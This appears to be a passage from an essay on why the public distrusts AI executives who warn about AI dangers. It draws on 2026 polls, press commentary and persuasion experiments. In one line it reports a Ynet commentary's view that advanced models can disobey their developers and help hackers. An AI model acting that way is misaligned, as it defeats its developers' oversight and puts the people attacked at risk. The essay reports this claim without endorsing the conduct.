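Some commentators believe AI is dangerous but still doubt the executives who warn about it. *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, welcomed the discussion of AI's risks but found the executives' promises of restraint hard to distinguish from "performative virtue signalling". It argued that they were reacting to a debate that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had started. That may explain the timing of the September statements, but it can't explain the warnings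 Amodei and Altman gave years earlier.

A commentary on the Israeli news site Ynet accepts that advanced models can disobey their developers and help hackers, but advises readers to remember who is describing these dangers. Its author suspects that a slowdown in the name of safety would give companies a convenient way to explain delays and heavy spending to investors. That suspicion would make most sense for a company with disappointing sales, but Anthropic's sales were growing very fast.

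In mid-September TechRadar complained that none of the executives had named a model that would be released later because of pacing. Amodei partly answered the complaint in November by announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

Investors reacted to the September essay before most of these writers did. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management said several major AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after it, a drop he thought excessive. He compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195, and didn't believe competing companies would do even that much. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, lost 4.8 per cent on the Monday, while the security company CrowdStrike gained nearly 14 per cent. People could have sold Broadcom because they expected somebody to act on what Amodei said, even if they didn't trust him or fear extinction. Other news from that weekend may also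 have influenced them.

### What the polls ask

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI's dangers or the people who run AI companies. The table draws on Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

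| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot Strategies, 23 March to 3 April | 1,087 adults, who answered aloud | "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" | A majority did not |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August | People aged 18 to 34 | Trust in named leaders to act responsibly with AI | More than 75% distrusted Amodei, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg |
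| CBS News and YouGov, 16 to 18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI may harm people, and whether companies will manage it responsibly by themselves | Most worried that it may, and few expected companies to manage it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they had not |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | As above | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
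| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Americans | AI as a possible threat to human survival, and independent safety standards for companies | 73% concerned about the threat, 86% in favour of standards |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Americans | The speed of AI's development | 64% said "too fast" |

Most of the public shares at least some of the executives' fear, but few people trust them to deal with it. None of these questions measures whether people think the executives mean their warnings or give them for profit. Respondents who think Amodei is sincere but reckless would say they don't trust him to act responsibly, and so would respondents who think he is a fraud. Pollsters could separate the two groups by asking whether a chief executive who warns about AI is mainly trying to inform people or to help his company.

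Slingshot Strategies' interviews come closest to separating belief in the warnings from trust in the person giving them. Interviewers read people Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether they trusted him to manage that risk. Slingshot reports that the warnings resonated with many respondents, most of whom still didn't want him in charge. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most people to manage the risk. Opinions about Musk are unusually strong, though, so the result may not apply to executives the public hardly knows.

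Amodei has been the most persistent in warning about AI, and he did worst of the three in the CNBC poll. Young people distrusted Zuckerberg slightly less, though he had called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. But TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) says the pollsters gave participants the names of nine technology leaders. Someone who doesn't recognise a name may choose distrust as the safer answer, and Slingshot found that most people knew too little about individual AI companies to tell them apart. A fair comparison would include only respondents who knew who Amodei was and what he had said.

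The source of the public's fear is also unclear. Landymore (2026) writes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a Politico poll shows most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But people can share executives' fear without having learned it from them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, but that news came with reports of the OpenAI hack and Coxon's resignation, which were alarming in themselves.

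The public's priorities differ from the executives' too. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were significantly concerned about AI threatening humans but much more worried about people using it to harm others. If the warnings were meant to distract the public from misuse, they had not succeeded.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have studied how people respond when a speaker argues for something that seems likely to hurt him. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview about the powers of the courts. The speaker was either a convicted criminal or a respected public official, and he argued for either stronger or weaker courts.

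The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would obviously have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones. His bad reputation hardly mattered once readers could see that he had nothing to gain.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) explained more of this in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Their participants read a politician's speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over a company polluting a river. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the politician had a background in business or in environmental causes, and told others that his audience favoured one side or the other.

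Readers thought the politician less biased, and changed their own opinions more, when his speech contradicted what they expected from his background or audience. A man with business ties who criticises a polluter seems to have been convinced by the facts. When a politician tells an environmental audience what it wants to hear, readers can attribute the speech to a wish to please the audience, whether or not the facts support it, and they also doubt his sincerity.

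Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker, and both apply to AI executives. Listeners may suspect a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker won't say what he believes, which is what the hype charge alleges. They may instead suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that his experience has given him a one-sided view. An executive who has spent ten years among people worried about superintelligence may be honest and still have heard too few good arguments on the other side. Proof that he gave the same warning in 2013 reduces the suspicion of reporting bias but could increase the suspicion of knowledge bias.

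The criminal's case for stronger courts worked because everyone could see that they would hurt him. An AI executive's warning lacks that advantage with listeners who believe the hype or capture charge, because they think the executive stands to gain from what looks like a sacrifice.

The odds formula shows that the same warning can raise one listener's trust in an executive and lower another's. In an example with invented numbers, two listeners both begin 50 per cent confident that an executive is sincere, and both think that 60 per cent of sincere executives would warn the public. The first thinks warnings are bad for business and expects only 20 per cent of insincere executives to give one, so hearing the warning raises her confidence to 75 per cent. The second thinks warnings are good for business and expects 75 per cent of insincere executives to give one. His confidence falls to about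 44 per cent, and it will fall further each time he hears a new kind of warning.

This may be why Anthropic's refusal of the American military's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons impressed people more than statements usually do. Slingshot's interviewers told respondents that the government had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and some respondents counted the blacklisting in Anthropic's favour. The company's loss was easy to see, as the criminal's was. The interviewers didn't mention that Anthropic might gain customers who admired its stand, and it isn't clear how many respondents thought of that themselves.

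Neither of the older experiments involved AI or a speaker who sells what he warns about. Researchers could adapt them by showing three groups the same warning about AI, attributed to a chief executive in one group, a professor with no shares in another and an employee who had resigned in the third. They could then tell half of each group that warnings may help AI companies raise money. If the charge of hype explains public distrust, this information should reduce trust in the executive much more than in the professor.

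In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi varied the message rather than the speaker. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This is direct evidence against the charge that such warnings distract the public from present harms. Legislatures might behave differently, because a committee that spends time on extinction has less time for problems such as biased lending software.

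### Candour or reassurance

Amodei argues that AI faces an old crisis of trust, which implies that frank talk about danger harms public trust no more than reassurance would. His critics in Washington disagree. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying in March that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", and cites an NBC poll in which only 26 per cent viewed AI positively.

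Long-running survey figures offer some support to both sides. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, according to IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal*. The figure was still 38 per cent in December 2022, so nearly all of the increase came in the following eight months, when ChatGPT spread around the world and hundreds of experts and executives signed the statement about extinction. Either could have caused the rise. The figure then stayed at about half for the next two years, although the executives kept up their warnings, which is hard to explain if the warnings are the main cause of public concern.

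Other pollsters found more movement. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. During that period, Amodei forecast heavy losses of office jobs, but companies also announced enormous spending on AI, and many more people began to encounter it at work.

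September 2026 provides a shorter test, because the warnings were prominent and most people had heard them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the two samples were of similar size, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. So a month of headlines about extinction had little immediate effect on this measure.

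Reassurance hasn't worked noticeably better. TechRadar (2026) says leaders' efforts to calm fears about jobs have not been very effective, and mentions Altman's attempt to play down a "jobs apocalypse". The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 25 to 11 per cent. These people heard warnings and reassurances together, often from the same executive, so the figures can't show what effect either would have had alone.

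Genetically modified food is a useful comparison because most experts were reassuring about it. IPS Journal reports that about 88 per cent of the scientists in one survey considered such food safe, yet the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37 per cent by 2014 and 27 per cent by 2020. The essay argues that people who can't judge the science go by whether they trust the institutions behind a technology. That supports Amodei's view that distrust has deeper causes than a few gloomy remarks, but it doesn't show that food companies would have done better by saying their products might be dangerous.

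The distrust predates the recent warnings. In an August 2023 YouGov poll listed by the campaign group Public Citizen, 82 per cent of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the poll. It was conducted three months after the extinction statement, so the public had already heard some warnings by then.

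These comparisons don't refute Amodei's claim, mainly because the public distrusts both executives who warn and executives who reassure. In a better test, one company would give a frank account of its risks to some randomly chosen people and a comforting account to others. Researchers would then ask both groups how much they trusted the company, and ask again after an accident. Reassurance may look like the better policy until something goes wrong, but a company that had described the danger in advance could at least say so afterward.

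People say companies' conduct would persuade them more than executives' replies. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* found that a large majority of AI users support a slowdown and think it would help build trust in the models. In YouGov interviews, Americans wanted AI that earns trust "through proof rather than hype". But respondents aren't always good at predicting what would change their minds, and a slowdown that outsiders can't verify might leave them as suspicious as before.
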